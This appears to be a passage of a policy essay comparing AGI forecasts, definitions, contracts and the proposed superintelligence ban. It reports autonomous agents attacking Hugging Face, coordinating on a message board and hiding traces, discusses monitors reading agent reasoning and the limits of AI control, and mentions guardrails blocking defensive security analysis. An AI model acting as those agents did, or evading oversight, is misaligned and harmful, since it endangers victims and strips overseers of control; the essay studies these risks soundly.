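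They also think the incidents support their "continuity hypothesis". The agents misbehaved in public while they were still far from able to do serious harm, and they hid their traces badly, which gave society time to react. This is true of the agents we know about, but an agent that hid its traces well would not be on the list, so we can't conclude from the known cases that all misbehaving agents hide them badly.

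The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, had already explained in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* why it doesn't expect control to be enough. It accepts that control works while AI is close to the human level and can usefully buy time. It compares much more capable systems to the staff of an intelligence agency. The agency needs secure computers, but it also has to make sure that its staff are not working for the enemy, because no computer security is good enough to make their loyalty irrelevant. On this view, a company that relies on AI for its security would have the same problem.

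So far, the evidence favours control for today's systems, since the monitoring software would have raised the alarm in July. This will hold only as long as people can read the agents' reasoning. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned in September that this ability is eroding fast, according to *AI 185 preference cascade*. If it disappears, people will no longer be able to rely on such monitoring, which is Kapoor and Narayanan's best example of a control that would have worked.

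### Whether defenders can keep up

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend countering criminal misuse of AI through resilience, which they define as the capacity of a system to withstand and adapt to harm. Their example is fuzzers, programs that find software flaws on a scale no person could match. Anyone can download one, yet they became mainly a tool for defence, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems than attackers do. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that governments could keep dangerous AI out of the wrong hands for long. Controls on nuclear weapons could rely on the difficulty of obtaining enriched uranium, but AI has no comparable physical bottleneck.

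The Hugging Face incident gives them some support. Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* reports that the company wanted AI to help it analyse the attack, but the safety guardrails on leading American models got in the way. It used GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, instead. Schneier's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026) argues that such restrictions give attackers an advantage, because newer models will attack software that older models wrote, and defenders will need the most capable models to protect it. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that frustration over the episode led Nvidia to launch an alliance of more than 40 organisations to develop open security tools.

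However, Narayanan and Kapoor's own account of diffusion implies a weakness in resilience, because defenders have to adopt something and attackers don't. A hospital that wants to use AI to find flaws in its network needs a budget, trained staff and permission to shut systems down for repairs. If a dangerous capability reaches open models within months and hospitals take years to improve their defences, the hospitals will be exposed for most of that time, and slower diffusion will prolong their exposure.

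Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect an easy transition either. They say schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are at real risk, and they blame slow government for the lack of investment so far. They accept that restricting access to the most advanced systems may help in the short run. In ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, the former US Navy secretary similarly argues that whoever gets a new cyber capability first has a significant but perishable advantage, so a delay helps only defenders who use it to repair their systems.

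Resilience is a stronger answer to biological risks than to cyber attacks, because biological weapons leave more time for defence. An attacker also has to obtain materials, use specialised equipment and acquire practical skill. The trial in which AI gave novices no clear advantage in a laboratory is consistent with these barriers. Governments can intervene at these steps, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA, which would help whether or not the attacker used AI.

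### AI research inside the laboratory

The concern about AI R&D automation is instead that capabilities could improve much faster than governments or other firms can respond. The AI Futures Project argues that slow diffusion would hardly delay this, because AI laboratories face little regulation, are unusually good at using AI, and can start using a new model immediately.

The companies' own figures have risen quickly. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimates that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings. OpenAI announced in *Research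 acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reports in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) that people had to intervene in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the system completed successfully.

By the bottleneck formula, if the 26% of the work that Claude leads took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. (This treats a share of the work as a share of the time, which may be wrong.) At 90%, it could go at most ten times as fast. The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is therefore more worrying than the present level, but nobody knows whether the remaining work is equally easy to hand over.

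In a small independent study, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Narayanan and Kapoor's *The newsletter at a glance* lists an essay on these two case studies titled "AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research". Two cases can't establish much about the average research project, and companies have released stronger models since. But the results are consistent with OpenAI's description of its AI intern, which does defined tasks while people set the priorities.

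Narayanan and Kapoor expect other bottlenecks, such as the cost of computing power and the need to learn from real use, to remain even if AI becomes good at research. The AI Futures Project replies that current AI learns slowly from real-world experience, but that future AI need not. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months because they need much less data than self-driving cars do. If AI came to learn as efficiently, the feedback loops that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on would become much shorter. This argument is stronger for driving than for medicine, where a trial may have to follow patients for two years however quickly the researcher learns from the results.

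### What the two camps concede

The AI Futures Project also rejects the evidence of slow adoption, arguing that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious users, such as hospitals buying a tool to predict sepsis, while the most aggressive users will set the pace. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their institutions, and a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI at least several times a week. These figures measure use rather than effect, and Danish workers who used chatbots every day earned no more than their colleagues. But the AI Futures Project's scenario depends mainly on adoption by AI laboratories, governments and armed forces, and averages for the whole economy are weak evidence about them.

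In 2025, authors from both camps met to look for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find hardly any. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which they published in Asterisk, defines "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt, act independently and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and can do virtually everything people can do, but faster and cheaper. This is much more demanding than matching people across most cognitive tasks.

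*AI 2027* concedes that AI is a normal technology until strong AGI arrives or is about to. Until then, people whose tasks AI takes over can move to other tasks, and automating part of AI research will speed up the whole only moderately, because something else will become the bottleneck. Anthropic's 26% is compatible with both views on this point. Only a clear acceleration in AI research itself would distinguish them.

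Narayanan and Kapoor concede that if companies developed and deployed strong AGI within the next decade, the result would not be normal at all, and their framework would have failed. They don't expect this, because they think whether a system is AGI depends on both the system and its environment. They argue that a company would therefore have to develop AGI through use in the real world, rather than build it in a laboratory and then release it, and that this would limit the speed of progress.

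This makes their concession smaller than it looks. If strong AGI can emerge only through long use in the world, a sudden strong AGI is nearly impossible by definition, so they have conceded only what would follow from something they rule out. The disagreement is about whether AI can acquire these abilities without that long contact with the world.

Some of the shared predictions can now be checked. One was that AI might match or beat the best humans on ARC-AGI-3 by 2027 or 2028, and Astra came close in September 2026 with OpenAI's preferred settings. Another was that AI before strong AGI would remain mostly a tool that could not operate by itself for long periods. But hundreds of agents kept up an attack on Hugging Face over three days without anyone directing them. Strong AGI may be a sensible line between a normal and an abnormal economy, but AI was already abnormal in its ability to act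 without direction well before reaching that line.

Both camps agree that rapid, secret AI progress would be dangerous and that governments should watch for it. They also agree that companies should report their systems' capabilities and safety incidents, and that AI should not yet control critical systems. Narayanan and Kapoor can accept these measures without believing that AGI is near, because overseeing a laboratory is useful whether or not it builds AGI.

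### AGI or a list of dangerous capabilities

These dangers all appeared before AGI, in the sense of AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. OpenAI classed Astra as Critical for cybersecurity although it could complete only about a fifth of projects on the Remote Labor Index. A safety duty triggered by AGI would probably not have covered the tests of July 2026. Danzig had warned a year earlier that waiting for a "messianic" AGI was a strategic mistake when "spiky" advances in particular fields already mattered.

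Kapoor and Narayanan want defences against specific risks, such as cyber attacks, biological weapons and military AI. They object to treating rogue agents as catastrophic in general, as if the risks were endless. With a list of specific risks, a government can test for each one and decide who has to prepare for it.

However, a list can cover only what somebody has thought of. Derek Thompson, the journalist Narayanan and Kapoor were replying to in May, argues that AI is unlike earlier technologies because even its developers do not know in advance what it will be able to do. The attack on Hugging Face partly supports him. A test of the agents' ability to find software flaws would have identified their hacking skill, but not that over a thousand of them would organise themselves through a message board.

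General ability might also explain why dangerous capabilities have arrived together. Writing good software requires a lot of knowledge about how software fails, and planning a long project takes many of the same skills as planning a long attack. Astra did extremely well in mathematics, unfamiliar games and hacking at about the same time.

A narrower explanation than general ability is that companies can train models most easily on tasks where a computer can check the result, such as proving theorems, writing programs, playing games and breaking into computer systems. These abilities would then improve together because the same training method suits them all, while skills that are hard to check would lag behind. This fits the unevenness better than general ability does, since Astra is much weaker at design work for freelance clients, where only a person can judge the result.

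On either explanation, a high score across many tests is a good reason to examine a model for dangerous capabilities, including ones not yet on any list. The score does not show that the model has them, and calling the model an AGI would add nothing to the examination. The case for general capability would be stronger if a model proved dangerous in a field where its developers had not trained it and its answers could not have been checked automatically.

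## Forecasts and expert surveys that use AGI as a target

Forecasters have mostly tried to predict when AGI will arrive, and their central dates range from 2028 to 2098. They disagree about how fast AI will improve, but much of the spread arises because they are predicting different events. A hospital that needs five years to secure its network wants to know something else, which is how long it has before criminals can use the most capable AI models.

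### How a question about AGI resolves

A forecasting question "resolves" when someone officially declares the outcome. Every question on Metaculus, which pools its users' forecasts, has criteria for what would count. Once a question has resolved, anyone can score the forecasts. A common measure, the Brier score, is (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the probability someone gave, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Scores over hundreds of questions make it clear who forecasts well.

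A forecasting question works only if strangers would apply its criteria in the same way, so Metaculus has replaced the idea of AGI with lists of tests. Its question about "weakly general" AI requires a single system to pass a Turing test, work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to, do well on the mathematics section of an American college entrance exam, and explore every room of the old video game Montezuma's Revenge. Its question about the "first general" AI requires a system to pass a harder Turing test, score highly in many academic subjects and in programming, and assemble a model car with robotic hands. In July 2026, Metaculus's central forecasts were August 2028 for the weaker system and October 2032 for the stronger one.

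Neither list matches what most people mean by AGI. An AI that could do every office job but couldn't control a robot would fail the harder list, and one that passed the easier list might be useless in an office. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research institute RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) suspect that checkable criteria make forecast dates too early, because a narrow target is easier to reach than the broad idea it stands for.

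The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines AGI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The question resolves when most members of the institute's panel of AI experts agree that such AI exists. In spring 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and, if it arrives by then, a median date of 2050. Superforecasters, people with excellent records on short-term questions, gave 2047.

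Experts give AGI about a 40% chance of arriving by 2050, rather than 50%. The 2050 date is their median if AGI arrives this century, and they allow a 20% chance that it won't (0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4).

A panel can use its judgement when a test goes out of date, but people may mistake a forecast of the panel's opinion for a forecast of events. The institute made this mistake when it published its first results in 2025. It had asked experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI progress had been "rapid", and the average answer was 23%. The institute reported this as a 23% probability of rapid progress. But an expert could be certain that 23% of the panel will choose that answer and also certain that those panelists will be wrong. After readers objected, the institute corrected the wording in its report and its post, according to a comment under *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert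 AI Panel*.

### Every task and every occupation

The best evidence that the wording matters comes from AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed authors at leading AI conferences since 2016. Its surveys use two similar-sounding definitions. "High-level machine intelligence" exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, while "full automation of labour" is possible when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

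An occupation consists of tasks. If machines could do everything a nurse does better and more cheaply, they could do the nurse's job, and the same is true of every other occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks. Yet researchers in the same surveys have consistently put it decades later:

| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation | Gap |
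|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The figures for 2023 come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). AI Impacts published the latest round only in September 2026, and a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), gives its results. If these dates are right, someone born in 2026 would be 16 when machines can do every task and 72 when they can do every occupation.

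Both dates are forecasts of capability, because AI Impacts asked when occupations would become automatable and told respondents to think about feasibility rather than adoption. The gap between the dates therefore doesn't show that respondents expected slow diffusion, and it isn't good evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's view. Sarma and colleagues write that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability, but the survey didn't ask about deployment.

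The researchers who ran the survey say they don't know why the gap is so large. The order of the questions may have contributed. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents had considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, and had named one they thought machines would take over last. Someone who has just thought about the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date than someone thinking about "every task" in the abstract. The gap is much smaller for early dates. In 2023, respondents gave a 10% chance of machines doing every task by 2027 and every occupation by 2037.

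Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) found a similar contrast in *The AI expectations gap*, which surveyed Americans and Anthropic's staff about concrete milestones instead of AGI. Of American adults, 39% expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, but only 5% of workers expect it to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then. Among Anthropic's staff, the figures were 91% and over half. These answers needn't be inconsistent, because AI could make a great discovery and still be unable to do most of a plumber's work. But reporting either result alone would give a misleading idea of how close people think AGI is.

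The latest AI Impacts survey has other limitations. Only 10% of the 19,874 researchers it contacted replied. It probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, who now publish less at the conferences it sampled from. The answers were 21 months old when they were published.

A newer poll produced very different results. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that Cybernews, a technology news site, surveyed 103 researchers in October 2026. Of these, 22% said AGI already exists and another 44% expected it within five years. The poll defined AGI as matching a well-trained person at a wide range of intellectual tasks, which is far easier than beating people at every task. Because the poll had so few respondents and used a different definition, we can't tell how much researchers' expectations have changed.

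To avoid confusing capability with adoption, the blogger Scott Alexander forecasts them separately. His Astral Codex Ten post *My AI Opinions* defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and he gives a 50% chance of reaching it by 2034. He also gives a 50% chance that the "diffusion gap", the time from AGI until AI actually does half of those jobs, will be under ten years. Someone who thinks he is too optimistic can therefore say whether they disagree about the technology or about its adoption.

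| Forecast | What has to happen | Central date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, "weakly general" | One system passes four tests | 2028 |
| Metaculus, "first general" | One system passes harder tests, including robotics | 2032 |
| Astral Codex Ten | AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 2034 |
| AI Impacts, tasks | Machines could do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Panel agrees that AI beats top professionals in non-physical work | 2050, if before 2100 |
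| AI Impacts, occupations | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2098 |

### Forecasts without a track record

In their April 2026 review, Sarma and colleagues conclude that AGI is a family of related targets rather than a single threshold. They distinguish three stages: a capability first exists, organisations deploy it, and society measurably changes. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right, because they may be describing different stages. Better definitions wouldn't end the disagreement, though. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data still reach very different conclusions. Language models drafted most of the review, which the researchers then checked and revised, so it is safer to take survey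 definitions from the surveys themselves.

They also say that no forecast of AGI has resolved, because AGI has not arrived. People who think current systems already qualify would reject that reason, but both of Metaculus's main AGI questions were still open in July 2026. Even detailed criteria can be awkward, as the easier question shows. It requires a single system to pass every part. Language models have long been good at the exam mathematics, but another part is a Turing test modelled on the Loebner Prize, which is no longer held.

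We can't know whose AGI forecasts to trust without resolved questions to check them against. An analysis of 95 older predictions, cited in the RAND review, found that experts' forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts or from predictions that had already failed. Forecasters tended to put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away, whenever they were writing. AI Impacts' most recent date for AI being able to do every task fits this pattern, at 18 years away, but its 2016 date of 2061 was 45 years away.

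Forecasters do have a record on shorter-term questions. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of actual progress. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI the most, and that experts had underestimated it too. Only the heads of AI companies had mostly been too optimistic, and only slightly. Todd isn't a neutral judge, since he argued in 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, though he says his own forecasts were too slow as well. His result is a good reason to distrust predictions that AI will soon stall. It is weaker evidence about AGI dates, because someone can predict next year's test scores well and still be wrong about how far AI is from AGI.

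Critics of AGI as a policy goal also cite surveys. In *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*, Salvaggio (2025) points to a survey of 475 AI researchers, 76% of whom thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. He concludes that policymakers should be suspicious of proposals centered on AGI. But the respondents were judging whether a method would work, not predicting when AGI would arrive. A researcher could doubt that larger models will be enough and still expect someone to discover a better approach within five years.

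The forecasts have consistently shifted toward earlier dates. The central forecast on Metaculus moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, and both of AI Impacts' dates have moved earlier in each round since 2022. Sarma and colleagues consider this shift much more reliable than any particular year. However, forecasters read each other's work, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent forecasters would be.

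### Wargames in which the definition changed the advice

Vague definitions of AGI matter because officials' advice can depend on which definition they have in mind, as it did in wargames run by RAND. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario called "Two Moonshots". Participants had to advise the American president after learning that China planned to spend $200 billion to achieve AGI within 12 months. They then heard that a leading American company wanted government support because it had crossed a performance threshold that it claimed was AGI.

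Participants' advice depended on how much time they thought the government had to respond, which depended on how they defined AGI. Those who thought AGI would give a lasting advantage to whoever reached it first wanted an aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures. Those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of America's lead in exchange for an understanding with China.

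Participants in the games weren't randomly assigned definitions of AGI, so those who already favoured confrontation may have preferred a definition that made AGI sound decisive. Still, the games illustrate how officials in a real crisis might have to decide within days whether the company's threshold mattered, when the company would have a financial interest in the answer. Participants wanted the government to be able to assess such claims itself.

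### Targets that could replace AGI

Several groups now forecast narrower milestones. The AI Futures Project uses the "automated coder", an AI system that could replace all the programmers at a leading AI company. Such a system might be very poor at law or medicine, and so fail most definitions of AGI, but it would matter because it could speed up AI research. The milestone requires more than writing code. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) quotes Anthropic's figure for November 2026, when Claude wrote more than 90% of the code the company merged. Anthropic still employs programmers, who decide what Claude should write and check the results.

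A broader target is the share of AI research that AI does. Sarma and colleagues suggest that policymakers should rethink their assumptions if AI systems "substantially" automate more than 50% of it. Whether this has already happened depends on what "substantially" means. The usual scale has six levels, from no AI involvement to full autonomy. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* reports Anthropic's estimate that more than 90% of its work is at or above the fourth level, "AI collaborates". But by the company's August figures, AI "leads", the fifth level, on only 26% of the work. A rule with a 50% trigger would have to name the level, and someone outside the company would have to check the ratings.

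OpenAI's research organisation uses 5.7 workdays of AI agents' effort for each workday of human labour, according to the same paper. Workdays are easier to count, but they measure effort rather than results, so an agent that fails a task five times still adds to the total.

Forecasts about such milestones can be more useful than a date for AGI because they can describe what would follow. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study that asked how likely it was that AI would soon advance as much in two years as it did from 2018 to 2024. AI forecasting experts said 20% and superforecasters said 8%. In scenarios where AI outperformed human researchers on month-long projects, forecasters raised the estimate to 18%. A government that shared their view would know to watch for AI that can outperform researchers on such projects.

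### METR's time horizon and its ceiling

The best-known substitute is METR's time horizon. METR measures how long skilled people take to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to AI agents. It fits a curve that relates an agent's chance of success to the length of the task. One way of writing the curve is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*),

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the time horizon, and *β* describes how sharply success declines as tasks get longer. If *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50%, so the horizon is the length of task that the agent completes half the time. If *h* is 12 hours and *β* is 1, the agent completes 80% of three-hour tasks. The hours are always those of a person, and the agent may finish much faster.

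METR's horizon estimates rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to 214 minutes for GPT-5 in August 2025 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In May, METR could say only that an early version of Claude Mythos had a horizon of at least 16 hours, because it considers anything above that unreliable with its current tasks. To find the point where an agent succeeds half the time, METR needs enough tasks that the agent often fails, but few of its tasks are long enough. Creating more is expensive because skilled people have to spend days on each one to establish how long it takes.

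The ceiling is well below METR's definition of AGI, which includes complex projects that take people months. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours. If the horizon doubled every four months from 16 hours in March 2026, it would reach a month around the middle of 2027, but METR couldn't confirm this without new tasks.

The same problem may affect a question that looks much clearer than one about AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would succeed at 80% of software tasks that take a person eight hours or more. The median expert said 2030, superforecasters 2028 and the public 2037. With *β* at 1, an agent that completes 80% of eight-hour tasks has a horizon of 32 hours, twice what METR can reliably measure, so AI could reach this threshold before anyone can resolve the question.

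Software is also only part of the economy. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers judge AI's attempts at more than 6,000 text-based tasks from an official US list of job tasks. On tasks that take a person about 90 minutes, models' success rate rose from roughly 60% in spring 2024 to over 70% by autumn 2025. If the trend continues, they expect success rates of 88 to 97% on most text-based tasks by 2030, though only at a minimally acceptable standard.

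Mertens and colleagues found that AI was improving gradually across many tasks at once, with little sign of sudden jumps. A single date for AGI is less informative if progress is gradual, because AI's measured abilities might be much the same the year before and the year after. However, the study's tasks leave out physical work. Records of AI use and employment remain a more direct guide for jobs policy, but not for security policy.

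### The case for preparing anyway

The main defence of AGI as a target is that governments often prepare for events they can't date or define precisely. Sarma and colleagues compare it to military planning, in which officials prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. Girven likewise describes the goal of the RAND wargames as preparedness rather than prediction.

RAND's *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* recommends that the president of the European Commission order an "AGI Preparedness Report" on how Europe could benefit from AGI, adapt its institutions and strengthen international stability. Work on such a report can begin while the term is still vague, because the report could examine several kinds of AI without settling which one counts as AGI.

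Participants in a discussion summarised in the Federation of American Scientists' *January 2026 AGI Global Risk* (2026) thought that definitions of AGI based on benchmarks were poorly suited to judging strategic risks. They preferred to focus on systems that can automate much of research, act independently for long periods or affect military outcomes. Several still saw the shift towards earlier forecast dates for AGI as a reason to begin planning.

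One objection to acting early is that people can justify almost any precaution by pointing to a sufficiently terrible possibility. Sarma and colleagues warn that the losses from acting too early, such as research that nobody pursues, are easy to overlook. They therefore recommend starting with measures that are worthwhile on any timeline, such as hiring people who can test AI systems, and stating explicitly which other measures depend on a particular date.

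Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 prediction about radiologists' jobs was wrong, and American hospitals would now have too few radiologists if they had stopped training them because of it. They would still have benefited from treating the prediction as a reason to learn how to test AI models on their own scans.

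## Contracts, bills and orders that name AGI or superintelligence

A government can prepare for AGI without defining it, but a contract that ends when AGI arrives, or a law that imprisons people for building superintelligence, needs a test for whether a particular system qualifies and someone to apply it. Two companies, members of Congress, a city council and the White House have used one of these terms in a formal document, with very different results.

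### The AGI clause between Microsoft and OpenAI

In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI, which agreed to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. The licence excluded AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when the company had built it. OpenAI wanted its non-profit board, rather than an investor, to control such a powerful technology.

This made OpenAI the judge of a question in which it had a large financial interest, because declaring AGI would have let it keep its newest models from Microsoft. The definition based on $100 billion in profit, which the companies reportedly agreed on in 2023, protected Microsoft better, because OpenAI couldn't meet it just by announcing an impressive model.

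In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI announced new terms that required an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032 whether or not AGI arrived, so the panel's decision mattered less than the board's once had. But OpenAI would pay Microsoft a share of its revenue only until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft would also lose its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods then or in 2030, whichever came first. The revenue share was reportedly 20%, so the panel's decision would determine whether OpenAI owed Microsoft $2 billion of every $10 billion it earned.

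A panel solves the problem of self-interest but not the problem of defining AGI. The companies' announcement didn't include a test for the panel to apply, so they would have had a strong reason to fight over who sat on it.

In April 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI reportedly removed the AGI clause from their agreement, so that their rights and payments no longer depended on AGI. This is some evidence that the term is too vague, since two companies with ample money and legal expertise tried using a board, a profit figure and a panel to decide when AGI had been reached, then abandoned the category. But they may have had other reasons. An investor in either company would prefer payments that end on a known date to payments that end when a panel votes, even if the panel's test is well defined.

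### The declarations of September 2026

Greg Brockman welcomed reporters to "the AGI era" about five months later. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, also claimed in September that AGI had arrived. But Sam Altman told CNBC in August 2025 that AGI was "not a super useful term", because different people and companies define it differently.

Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted that such an announcement would not be "an actionable event", and so far they seem to be right. Brockman's words did not change what OpenAI owed Microsoft, because the AGI clause was already gone. In the same week, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by Sanders's office, justifies the bill by citing the attack on Hugging Face, similar incidents at other companies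 and the use of AI to create new viruses. It doesn't mention the claim that AGI had arrived. Share prices can't show whether that claim had an effect of its own, because investors learned what Astra could do at about the same time as they heard what Brockman called it.

But this is a weak test of the prediction, because Brockman left readers to decide whether Astra was AGI and made no formal declaration that could trigger a contract. If OpenAI had made one between October 2025 and April 2026, experts would have had to meet and vote, with billions of dollars at stake. Narayanan and Kapoor are arguing about economic effects, which don't begin on a particular day. A contract or a law can still attach consequences to a declaration, even if the economy doesn't change when someone makes it.

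### How the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act defines its target

Sanders and Casar introduced a bill on 23 September, numbered S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House. It would permanently ban superintelligence, ban systems with certain traits that could lead to it, and pause work on other advanced AI.

The definition of superintelligence changed before the bill was introduced. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary from early September, defined it as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that people could easily modify to do so. This is close to the usual definition of AGI. By 23 September the sponsors had raised the threshold to AI that "exceeds" human performance across "most domains", according to their announcement, reproduced in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce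 Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

The difference is large. A system that equals people in 70 out of 100 domains and exceeds them in the other 30 would meet the earlier definition, because it matches or exceeds people in every domain, but not the later one, which requires it to exceed them in most domains.

Neither wording specifies which people to compare the system with. Astra probably exceeds the average adult in many academic subjects, and a prosecutor could argue that these subjects make up most domains. The company could reply that the right comparison is with professionals, and that Astra completes only about a fifth of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

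A system would also count as superintelligence if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Nobody can test for this directly, so inspectors would have to use substitutes such as simulated attacks. Whether a system could overthrow a government also depends on the government's defenses and on what people have let the system control. Narayanan and Kapoor made the same objection to the definition in OpenAI's charter.

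### Precursor traits and existing models

The ban on "superintelligence precursor characteristics" could matter much sooner than the ban on superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an opinion piece in a libertarian magazine, says the bill defines these as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displayed even one. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and another is the capacity to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions.

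Reason argues that the bill would outlaw the models that leading laboratories develop today, and its best evidence comes from the sponsors. In their announcement, Sanders and Casar wrote that AI models can already hack into computers and "automate research to build smarter AI". Reason also cites METR's estimate from November that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because Anthropic used AI in its research. People could debate whether a doubling "greatly" accelerates research, Reason concedes, but the word "automate" has no such qualifier. (METR's estimate also matters to the dispute between the AI Futures Project and Narayanan and Kapoor, because it is evidence that AI research itself has begun to speed up.)

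The argument is plausible, but a court might disagree. Automating "the process" of AI research could mean doing all of it without people, and Anthropic reports that Claude led only 26% of the company's research in August. The trait of deceiving humans may be harder to read narrowly. Almost any chatbot can write a convincing lie if a user asks for one, so a literal reading would cover nearly every language model in use.

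The sponsors don't seem to want this. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he hopes the technology will lead to medical breakthroughs. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* also reports that the bill wouldn't automatically prohibit every existing chatbot. To make sure of that, Congress would have to specify how well a system can deceive people, or how much research it can automate, before the ban applies.

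The pause on advanced AI is much easier to apply. It covers systems whose training took 10^25 or more operations (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). A company can estimate this number before training starts, but it may not find out whether a model can hack or deceive until after building it, when it would already possess a banned system.

### Who would enforce the ban

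A new Department of Artificial Intelligence would enforce the ban, with technical advice from a board of experts. The pause would begin at once and end when the department had a full staff and clear rules. After that, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI, and would need its approval before deploying a system. The department could also order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or make it inoperable.

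A permanent expert body could answer many of the questions that the definitions leave open. It could choose the tests and tell a company, before it broke the law, whether the statute covered its system. It could rule, for example, that the hospital's scan reader was neither superintelligent nor a precursor. But criminal courts would also have to apply the statute. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could lose their right to operate, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

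Reason objects that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. People generally act recklessly when they knowingly take a serious and unjustified risk. An engineer who kept training a model while suspecting that it might learn to deceive people could therefore be guilty even if she hoped it wouldn't. American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for ordinary people to know what it forbids, so they might refuse to enforce a broad definition against the companies it was meant to stop.

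### Precaution and signalling

The sponsors want to act now mainly as a precaution. Sanders fears a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl or a global pandemic, and thinks it irresponsible to let companies build more advanced systems when their leaders admit they are losing control. If the possible loss is that large, it makes sense to prefer a definition that covers too much to one that covers too little, because missing a dangerous system could be catastrophic and banning a harmless one would only sacrifice its benefits. But those benefits could also be large, especially if the ban covers most of the models people already use, and this weakens the argument.

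Sanders and Casar also say the bill would hold companies to their own promises. Meta and OpenAI had said they would stop development if they could not make their systems safe, and Anthropic had promised in 2023 to pause if its models outpaced its safeguards. These promises were about dangerous capabilities and inadequate safeguards, so a law could enforce them without defining superintelligence.

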